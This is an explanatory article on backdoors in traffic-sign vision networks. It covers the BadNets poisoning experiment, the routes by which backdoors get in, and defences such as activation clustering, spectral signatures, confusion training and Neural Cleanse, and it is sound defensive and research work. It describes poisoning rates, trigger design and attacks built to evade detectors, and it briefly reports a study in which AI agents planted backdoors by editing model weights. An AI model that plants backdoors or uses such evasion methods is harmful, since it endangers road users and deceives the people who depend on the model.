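# Detecting and removing backdoors in neural networks for safety-critical vision

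## What a backdoor in a vision model is

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a vision model, the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong label for an image. For example, a network that reads traffic signs may pass all its tests but still label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a certain sticker is on it. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars rely on vision networks to read signs, find pedestrians and follow lanes.

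A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers, rather than from rules written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. A person cannot tell by reading the weights whether the network has learned an extra rule. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo et al., 2022) dates the earliest demonstrations of backdoor attacks to 2017.

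### The BadNets experiment

In one of those demonstrations, described in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an object detector, a perception model that draws boxes around objects in a scene and labels them, on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They then trained further copies on data that included poisoned images, which are training images that an attacker has altered or mislabelled to teach the model a backdoor. The poisoned images showed stop signs labelled "speed limit", with a small picture added near the bottom of the sign as the trigger. Each model had a different trigger, either a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note.

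| Model | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three models misread more than 90% of triggered stop signs, while their average accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of the honest model. The paper's introduction gives the loss of accuracy as below 1%, which is true for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb. The averages also hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, which occurred in every backdoored model and was 12 percentage points for the bomb. A buyer could have noticed this drop by comparing the model with an honest one, but a buyer who only checked that average accuracy met an agreed threshold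 would probably have accepted all three.

A variant of the experiment, in which the trigger sent any sign to a random wrong class, tested whether the sticker alone could confuse a network. The network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the signs with a yellow square correctly, against 1.3% for the backdoored one, so the backdoor caused most of the errors.

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger learned from digitally altered pictures can therefore work as a physical object, though one photograph can't establish how often it works across different distances, angles and weather conditions.

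The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. Developers often take a finished network and retrain only its last layers for a related job, which saves time and data. When Gu and colleagues did this with clean images of Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A model they retrained in the same way from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The larger drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from a version of the backdoor they deliberately strengthened.

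Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ, giving *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the layer's weights and constants. The values *a*ᵢ for a given image are the network's activations, and a unit called a neuron computes each one. Gu and colleagues then averaged the activations of one late layer over clean images and over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons responded only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the rest.

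Many defences look for a trace of this sort, but its location varied between the two networks studied, even though the triggers were simple and visible. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the same paper reports filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer. It reports no such filters in the sign model, possibly because the triggers there appeared at many sizes and angles and the network had to build a recogniser over several layers.

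### An exact definition

Let *f* be the model, so that *f*(*x*) is the label it gives to image *x*. Let *T* be the trigger function, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it. The source class *s* is the true class of the images on which the trigger works, and the target class *t* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The model has a backdoor if someone has arranged for both of these to hold:

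- *f*(*x*) is the correct label for nearly all ordinary images, including those of class *s*;
- *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* for nearly all images *x* of class *s*.

Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the yellow-square model, these were 89.3% and 90.3%, respectively. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy would not be deployed and one with a low attack success rate would be of little use to the attacker.

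The source class may be a single class, as with the stop signs, or every class except the target. The trigger need not be a sticker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes triggers that spread a barely visible change over the whole picture and triggers that consist of something already in the scene, such as a red car. With the second kind, the attacker alters no pixels and only mislabels the training images that happen to contain the feature. *T* then has nothing to add to an image, so Gu and colleagues' more general definition of the trigger, as a yes-or-no property of the input, fits better. A trigger made of ordinary objects can turn up on the road by chance.

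Ordinary testing fails to find a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. A developer sets aside some labelled images, runs the model on them and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. This accuracy does not measure what the model does when the trigger appears, and adding more images of the same kind does not help. A tester cannot try every possible trigger either, because a black-and-white patch of only five by five pixels can take about 33 million forms, before any choice of colour, size or position. The attacker does not need to know which images the tester will use.

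### Adversarial examples and plain errors

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to cause an error in a network trained without tampering. The attacker finds the change after training, by searching for a weakness the network already has. With a backdoor, the attacker acts earlier and creates the weakness. Gu and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker more freedom over how the trigger looks. Stickers designed to fool an untampered network must carry whatever pattern works, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a yellow square or anything else a passer-by would ignore.

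The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks that work without any tampering in training. Black-and-white stripes in a scene could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Inspecting the model for planted behaviour would not help, because it has none.

From the outside, a backdoor and an adversarial example can look alike. Suppose an inspector finds a patch that turns the model's answer into "speed limit" on almost any image. The patch may be a trigger that somebody trained into the model, an adversarial pattern that works on many images, or a natural trigger, which controls the model's output although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues treat this overlap as a serious obstacle to measuring defences. They made the models for their trials as resistant to adversarial examples as they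 reasonably could, so that planted triggers would stand out more.

A plain training error is easier to distinguish from a backdoor in principle, because it occurs on ordinary images and lowers the network's clean accuracy. A network that often confuses two kinds of sign is an example. In practice, when a finished model persistently mislabels one category, the cause may be either poor training or a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout their programme and often came from misclassification. They responded by requiring high accuracy in the test models, which is not an option for defenders who receive a mediocre model from a supplier.

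### How a backdoor gets into a model

In the research literature, the most common way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. An attacker who can add or relabel a small part of the training images may not need access to the model. This is plausible for large image collections because few developers can check every image. Reese and colleagues describe collections hosted across many web domains, some of which expire and come up for sale. Anyone who buys one of these domains controls images that developers continue to download and trust. A company that trains its own model in-house is therefore still exposed to this attack.

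Outsourced training gives an attacker much more control. The customer specifies the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the required accuracy, while the trainer controls everything else, including the data, the procedure and the final weights. *BadNets* focuses mainly on this scenario. A user who downloads a ready-made model is in much the same position, and also risks getting a file that somebody has replaced along the way. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of image models, and found 22 entries without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is unchanged. Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the discrepancy.

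Someone with access to the trained model's file, such as an intruder or an employee, can instead edit the weights directly, which leaves no poisoned data to inspect. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) showed that AI agents can plant backdoors this way in models that process images and text. The models were for content moderation and text reading, not driving.

The rarest way to insert a backdoor is through the architecture. The attacker hides the behaviour in the network's components, such as the function a layer applies to its inputs, without changing the data or the weights. A defender who examines only the images and the weights may miss it.

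### The public record

A search of the web and news coverage up to early December 2026 found only research demonstrations, and no publicly confirmed backdoor in a deployed driving system. The search did not cover incident databases or vehicle-recall records, so it could have missed a case.

Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. They ran their programme's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor in AI agents in November 2026, and that the company had not observed attackers using the technique.

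Attackers use model files to deliver ordinary malware. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the harmful code was at the end of the file, and a text template that accompanies the model exposed users to it. These were not backdoors in the sense used here, because the networks had not learned the harmful behavior in training, but they show that people publish tampered models and others download them.

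Manufacturers can take some comfort from the fact that years of research have produced many demonstrations but no known attack on a car. However, a backdoor is designed to pass tests, and if one made a car run a stop sign, the failure would look like an ordinary perception error. To find the cause, investigators would need to suspect the sticker and test the model with and without it. An attacker who can reach a sign can also cover it or take it down, which is easier and requires no access to the model. But with a backdoor, the same inconspicuous sticker would work on every vehicle that runs the model, while human drivers would still see a normal stop sign.

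### What the defender holds

Published defences differ most in what the defender must have. For example, a company that bought a finished model without its training images cannot use a method that needs them.

A developer who holds the training data can examine the images and labels. Poisoned images may stand out from others with the same label, either to the eye or in the activations they produce in a trained network. If they do, the developer can delete them and train again, so the backdoor never reaches the product. Holding the data does not protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards.

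A buyer typically holds the finished model and a clean set, a small collection of trusted images. TrojAI concentrated on this case because many organisations obtain models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. The buyer can read the weights, run the clean images through the network and record the activations, but does not know whether there is a trigger or what it is. The buyer can use a scanner, a method that judges whether a trained model has a backdoor, or attempt repair, which means trying to remove the behaviour without knowing for certain that it exists. Both methods may depend on the clean set being free of tampered images. The clean set is usually small because a buyer with enough trusted images to train a good model could do so and would not need the supplier's.

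The operator of a vehicle may have even less to work with. If the perception system arrives as a sealed unit, the operator can only observe the images that reach it in use and the labels it produces. An input filter, which checks each image at run time, can work with this limited access. It has one advantage over a scanner. An attack cannot succeed unless the trigger is in the picture, so the filter can examine the trigger directly, while a scanner has to search for it without an example. However, the filter must be fast and make very few mistakes. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers 1,800 a minute, so a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of them would raise 18 false alarms a minute.

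A car maker that trains its own models can occupy each of these positions in turn. Reese and colleagues recommend layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough.

### Scoring a scanner

A scanner usually gives each model a score, with higher values meaning more suspicion. Users must then choose a threshold and reject models that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also rejects more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models rejected at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, summarises the scanner's performance in one number.

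The ROC-AUC is the chance that the scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

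The measure does not depend on how common backdoors are, so it is convenient for comparing scanners but easy to misread as a forecast of how useful they will be in practice. About half of the models that the TrojAI teams built contained a backdoor. Suppose a scanner, at its chosen threshold, flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If half the models in a collection are backdoored, nine out of ten flagged models are backdoored. If only one model in a thousand is backdoored, fewer than one in a hundred flagged models are.

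## Finding poisoned images in the training data

A developer who has the training images can try to find and delete the poisoned ones before training the final model. Checking every image by eye is rarely practical. Sorting the images by their pixels works poorly because ordinary photographs of the same kind of sign already differ a lot.

Most methods compare activations instead. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explained why this should help. A network trained on poisoned data gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a sticker. Its activations should differ, however, because it responds to speed-limit features in the real signs but to stop-sign features and the sticker in the others. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, sorting by activations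 put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when sorting by pixels.

*Latent separability* is the usual name for the assumption that poisoned and clean images are separated in the network's activations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every method of finding poisoned images needs an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

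### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the images by label and treat each group separately.
4. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique. Distances between points mean little when each point has thousands of coordinates.
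5. Split each group in two with k-means. This procedure places two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.

K-means returns two clusters even when no images are poisoned, so the developer still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Suppose 1,000 training images are labeled "speed limit", but 150 of them show stop signs with a sticker. If the activations separate cleanly, one cluster contains the 850 images of real speed-limit signs and the other contains the 150 images of stop signs.

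The test that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30. A developer who assumes that an attacker can poison at most 20% of a class would therefore flag the cluster of 150 images.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all images. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

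The most reliable test in their experiments was exclusionary reclassification. The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to label the excluded images. Let *l* be the number that receive their original label and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio *l*/*p* below 1 indicates poison. In the example, the new model has not been trained to associate the sticker with "speed limit", so it might label 135 of the 150 images as stop signs and 6 as speed limits. The ratio would be 6/135, or about 0.04, and the 135 stop sign labels would also identify the source class. The test requires an additional training run.

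Chen and colleagues tested the method on LISA, a collection of US road signs filmed from a moving car. They cropped the signs to 32 by 32 pixels, sorted them into five classes, and added stop signs with a Post-it-like trigger to the speed-limit class, much as in the BadNets experiment. At poisoning rates of 15% and 33%, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images without error. They also poisoned the warning-sign class with both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and compared each class with an untouched version.

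| Class | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, poisoned | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Speed limit, clean | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Warning, poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |

The silhouette score barely distinguishes the speed-limit classes and does not distinguish the warning classes. Cluster size does better, but 29% is close to the most uneven split in clean data. Only the reclassification ratio clearly distinguishes the classes in both cases.

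The developer can also look at the average image of a cluster, which in this experiment was recognisably a stop sign with a note on it. The developer can then repair the model by deleting the poisoned images and retraining from scratch, or by correcting their labels and continuing training. On the digits, the second method took 14 passes instead of 80.

### A clean class that splits by itself

Now suppose that all 1,000 images show real speed-limit signs, but 850 were taken during the day and 150 at night. If the network responds differently to dark pictures, k-means may again return clusters of 850 and 150. The size test then flags the night photographs. The silhouette score may flag them too, since two clusters fit the data well.

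Exclusionary reclassification is more likely to pass a harmless cluster of night-time speed-limit signs. A model trained on the daytime signs would probably still recognise many of the night-time ones. If it labelled 90 of them "speed limit" and 30 "warning", the ratio would be 3 and the cluster would pass. But if it mislabelled enough of them because of the darkness, the ratio could fall below 1. A developer who then deleted the cluster without looking at it would be left with no night-time speed-limit signs in the training data.

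Chen and colleagues expected natural variation within a class to affect the method less than poison does, because a network has to learn the differences between classes but not those within one. To test this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. It also made no errors on the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes.

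Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) observe in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that clean classes split into several clusters in practice. This makes a two-way split unsuitable. For example, a class with day, night and poisoned images has three groups, so k-means with two clusters may group the poisoned images with the day or night ones.

### Spectral signatures

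Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, avoid clustering and give each image an outlier score. For the *n* images with a given label, let *R*(*x*ᵢ) be the list of activations for image *x*ᵢ, and let *R̄* be the average of these lists. Subtracting the average from each list and stacking the results gives a matrix, whose top right singular vector *v* is the direction in which the activations vary most. The score of image *x*ᵢ is

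τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

which is the squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every label, and trains again from scratch.

Suppose the two groups in the example lie ten units apart along *v*. The average is closer to the larger group, at 1.5 units from the 850 real speed-limit signs and 8.5 units from the 150 stop signs. Their scores are 2.25 and 72.25. With a limit of 150, the rule removes all the stop signs and 75 real speed-limit signs, or 225 images in total. It would also remove 225 images from a class with no poison, because it has no step for deciding whether a class is clean.

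Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of the 16 main runs and 57 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean model made the same mistake.

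Day and night photographs are a problem here too. If they differ from each other more than the poisoned images differ from the rest, *v* captures the difference between day and night, and the rule removes night photographs and leaves the poisoned stop signs in. Tran and colleagues tested a similar case by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and poisoning it with cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. The cars evidently differed from the pets more than the cats differed from the dogs, but two kinds of road sign may not differ from each other more than day photographs differ from night ones.

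### The share of poisoned images

Small amounts of poison are harder to find, and the mathematics of spectral signatures shows why. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and σ² an upper limit on the variance of each group's activations in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups, apart from a fraction below ε of each, if the distance *d* between the group averages satisfies

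*d*² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition requires the averages to be about 6.3σ apart with 15% poison and about 17.3σ apart with 2%. Closer groups may still separate in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The required distance grows as the share of poison falls because a few poisoned images contribute little to the overall variation, so *v* may point in another direction.

A road-sign attacker does not always need an amount of poison that is easy to find. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 52,000 images in 43 classes. They put a three-by-three-pixel sticker on 50 km/h signs and labelled them 80 km/h. The attack success rate was 100% even when only 2% of the images in the 80 km/h class were poisoned. Chen and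 colleagues, who used a different dataset, could not plant a working backdoor in their LISA model with 10% poison or less.

Another method clusters heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to the label. The sticker on a poisoned sign dominates its heatmap, and the method compares heatmaps using a distance that ignores the sticker's position on the sign. Its developers compared it with activation clustering and told both methods which class to examine.

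| Poisoned share of class | Activation clustering: poisoned images found | Activation clustering: clean images flagged | Heatmaps: poisoned images found | Heatmaps: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 46.1% |

At a 2% poisoning rate, activation clustering and the heatmap method both split the genuine signs roughly in half and missed every poisoned one. Heatmaps did much better at 5%, but they take far longer to compute. Schulth and colleagues suggest using activation clustering as a first check, then heatmaps for the classes that look suspicious.

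The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the dataset and the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer, 2019) evaluated how well backdoor attacks work on several driving datasets, since a result on one collection of signs may not hold on another. The study did not cover ways of finding the poisoned images.

Activation clustering also fails when most of a class is poisoned, because it labels the smaller cluster as poisoned. When Guo and colleagues poisoned 55% of a class of handwritten digits, the method ranked nearly every clean image as more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

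### Testing what a cluster does

Guo and colleagues' method drops the assumptions about cluster size and number. It groups the activations by density, so a class can form as many clusters as it has dense regions. It then checks whether each cluster behaves like a trigger, which requires a small clean set with images from every class.

The developer first subtracts the average activations of clean images in a class from the average activations of the cluster. For the stickered stop signs, the difference should contain whatever the network uses to recognise the sticker. The developer then adds this difference to the activations of clean images from other classes and runs the results through the last part of the network. If the network labels most of them "speed limit", the cluster is poisoned. For a cluster of night photographs, the difference mainly represents darkness, and adding it to the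 activations of a yield sign should not change the label to "speed limit".

Guo and colleagues tested their detection method on 16 GTSRB classes, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Its average ROC-AUC for ranking images, rather than models, was 0.993, compared with 0.897 for activation clustering. With 5% poison, the figures were 0.983 and 0.793. At a threshold they set using clean images, they found 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean ones in the target class.

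In the experiments, no threshold for activation clustering worked at every level of poison. In one digit experiment with 36% poison, the method ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold chosen on clean data caught none of the poisoned ones. A developer who does not know the share of poison in advance therefore cannot rely on a good ROC-AUC alone, because it measures only how well the method ranks images.

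### When the activations overlap

All these methods need poisoned and clean images to differ in the activations of a normally trained network. Guo et al. note that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not produce enough of a difference. An attacker can also deliberately make the activations overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against such an attack. Each target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and spectral signatures flagged 135. In most of the class pairs tested, none of the 135 was poisoned, even though the defender had been told which class to inspect.

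A similar overlap can arise without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to images with natural triggers. The silhouette scores of sets with and without such images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than those with triggers.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison on road signs in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They ran nine attacks on GTSRB, keeping the share of poisoned images as low as each attack allowed. The table shows five of these attacks and the effect of running each method on data with no poison. Confusion training is their own method.

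| GTSRB test | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch: poisoned images found | 97.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Faint pattern blended into the image: found | 95.6% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Slight warping of the image: found | 0% | 54.0% | 99.6% |
| Patch, designed for overlap: found | 0% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Blended pattern, designed for overlap: found | 0% | 43.4% | 98.3% |
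| No poison: clean images removed | 7.1% | 39.1% | 3.3% |

The spectral signatures method removed 39.1% of a clean dataset, probably because its fixed removal rule takes images from every class and some GTSRB classes are small.

A model can still learn the backdoor after most of the poisoned images are removed. Activation clustering found 95.6% of the images with the blended pattern, but a model retrained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 71.8%. With the small patch, removing 97.0% of the poisoned images reduced the rate to 0.2%. A developer therefore cannot judge from the detection rate alone whether the cleaned dataset is safe to use. The only direct check is to measure attack success after retraining, which requires knowing the trigger.

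Methods that worked well on ordinary photographs did not always work on road signs. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, kept the success rate of every attack low on CIFAR-10, but on the road-sign dataset GTSRB it found none of the poisoned images in four of the nine attacks.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders give up an advantage when they train a model normally and hope the poisoned images will stand out. The attacker cannot interfere after handing over the data, but the defender can train on it in any way that makes poisoned images easier to find. The resulting model does not need to be accurate, because it is only used to find those images.

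Confusion training begins with the ordinary, possibly backdoored model. Each training step combines a batch of suspect images with a batch from the clean set to which the defender has given random wrong labels. The method minimises

[ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled clean batch)] / λ

where ℓ is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answers disagree with the labels supplied, and λ is set so that the mislabelled images count for more. The wrong labels change at every step, so the model cannot memorise them.

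After training on a clean set with wrong labels, the model no longer recognises ordinary signs, including real speed-limit signs. It still connects the sticker with "speed limit" because the clean set contains no stickers. An image is therefore suspect if the model still gives it the label it has in the training data. The method repeats this process several times, discarding the images with the highest loss each time, so that poisoned images make up a growing share of those left.

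Across the nine GTSRB attacks, confusion training found at least 94.2% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed at most 2.6% of the clean ones. Models retrained on the cleaned data had attack success rates below 2% and clean accuracy of at least 96.0%, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary model trained on unpoisoned data. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found nearly all poisoned images in most cases, even when they made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the dataset. It found slightly fewer at 0.1% against the attacks designed for overlap.

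The method depends on the size and coverage of the clean set. Qi and colleagues normally used 2,000 images, which did not need labels. With only 250 on CIFAR-10, the share of clean images wrongly removed rose as high as 21.4%, and detection of one of the overlap attacks fell to 84.3%. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91% because the dataset was large enough to lose that many images. A clean set of road signs without night photographs could cause a similar problem, because the model might keep recognising signs at night and the method would then flag those images as poisoned.

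The choice of network also matters. Two common architectures, VGG16 and DenseNet121, often failed, apparently because they are harder to train under these conditions. The developer can still use either one for the final model after cleaning the data with a different network.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also detects poisoned images without relying on clusters. It uses the loss, which is usually lower for poisoned images because networks learn a trigger more easily than the varied appearance of a real class. Some clean images are just as easy to learn, so no fixed threshold separates the two. The method instead retrains the model on the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and trains it to do badly on the other half. This strengthens the backdoor and weakens everything else the model has learned. The method then uses this model as a reference to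 filter out poisoned images before training a clean model.

Other methods rely more on trusted images. *SCR* (2026) compares the training data with a small, labelled clean set and does not require knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the share of poisoned images. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a dataset by measuring how similar its images are to verified examples. Both methods need someone to establish that the reference images are clean.

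*RPP* (2026) adds a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated conditions. It is also designed to work when some classes have many more images than others, a practical concern for road signs. Schulth and colleagues originally wanted to attack the stop-sign class in GTSRB but decided against it because the class had too few images.

It is hard to say which recent method is best. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they differ widely in their experimental set-ups, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It also compared 16 defences on handwritten digits and two collections of general photographs, but not on road signs.

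### When there is no training data to inspect

A buyer who receives only a finished model cannot use any of these methods. A supplier could provide a dataset along with the model, but the buyer would have to either trust that the model was trained on that dataset or train a new model on it.

Inspecting the training data also misses backdoors that an attacker planted through the weights or the architecture. It does not help a developer who downloads a network that already contains a backdoor and retrains it on clean pictures, as in the Swedish-sign experiment.

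## Reconstructing the trigger from a trained model

A buyer who has only the finished model and a set of clean images can still look for a trigger using trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a pattern that would act as one. If a small pattern makes the model classify almost any sign as "speed limit", and no comparable pattern exists for the other classes, the model probably has a backdoor.

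Trying every pattern would take far too long, so the search normally uses gradients. In training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. The same calculation can show how to change each pixel of an image to make the model more likely to answer "speed limit". The buyer keeps the weights fixed and improves the pattern step by step. This requires access to the weights, so it does not work on a sealed unit that only returns labels.

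### Neural Cleanse

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced. They reasoned that a clean model needs a large change before it reads every stop sign, yield sign and warning sign as a speed limit, because the change has to override whatever made each sign recognisable. A backdoor provides a shortcut. Let δᵢ be the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into class *i*, and let |*T*| be the size of the trigger. If *t* is the target class, then

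δₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ δᵢ for every other class *i*

The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor if the trigger works on images of every class. The second rests on the assumption that the attacker prefers a small trigger because people might notice a large one.

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image *x*′ is

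*x*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *m*ᵢⱼ) · *x*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ

for the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, with the same mask value for red, green and blue. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it was, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. If the original brightness is 200, the pattern's is 40 and the mask value is 0.25, the new brightness is 150 + 10 = 160. Real stickers correspond to values of 0 or 1, but values in between let the search change the mask gradually.

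For each class *t*, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

over the images in the clean set. The loss ℓ is low when the model labels the altered images *t*. The second term, |*m*|, is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is simply the sum of its values. A mask that fully covers a square of four by four pixels and nothing else has an L1 norm of 16. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. The procedure adjusts λ as it goes, so that the mask shrinks as far as possible while more than 99% of the altered images still receive the label *t*.

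The buyer repeats the search for every class. A model that recognizes 43 kinds of sign yields 43 masks, and the buyer then has to decide whether one of them is abnormally small.

### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse makes this decision with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The method takes the median of the mask sizes, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is

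|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because one very small mask would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, making that mask look less unusual. The method marks a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

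Suppose the masks for a model's seven classes have sizes 15, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61 and 64. The median is 58. The distances from it are 43, 6, 3, 0, 2, 3 and 6, and their median is 3. The smallest mask has an index of 43 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 9.7, so the method flags the model. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.3.

Another model gives masks of 20, 35, 40, 55, 60, 75 and 90. The median is 55 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of 35 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 1.2. If the mask of 20 came from a real trigger, the method would miss it. Even a single-pixel trigger would score only 1.8, so the method could not catch a trigger of any size in this model. Detection therefore depends on how much the masks of the clean classes vary, as well as on the trigger.

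Wang and colleagues say that a value above 2 has a better than 95% chance of being an outlier if the mask sizes are normally distributed. That probability applies to each class separately. About one value in 44 in a normal distribution lies this far below the middle, so a clean model with 43 classes would produce about one false alarm on average. The clean models in their experiments all stayed below 2, so they evidently had fewer very small masks than a normal distribution would predict.

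### Results on road signs

For the main test on road signs, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on GTSRB. The trigger was a white four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering 1.6% of the image. The attack success rate was 97.4%, and accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a clean model.

Neural Cleanse flagged the model, identified the correct target class and flagged none of the other 42. The recovered mask had an L1 norm of 14.71, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and was in the same corner, although many of its pixels were not white. The network also responded similarly to the two patterns. In the second-to-last layer, the 1% of neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original.

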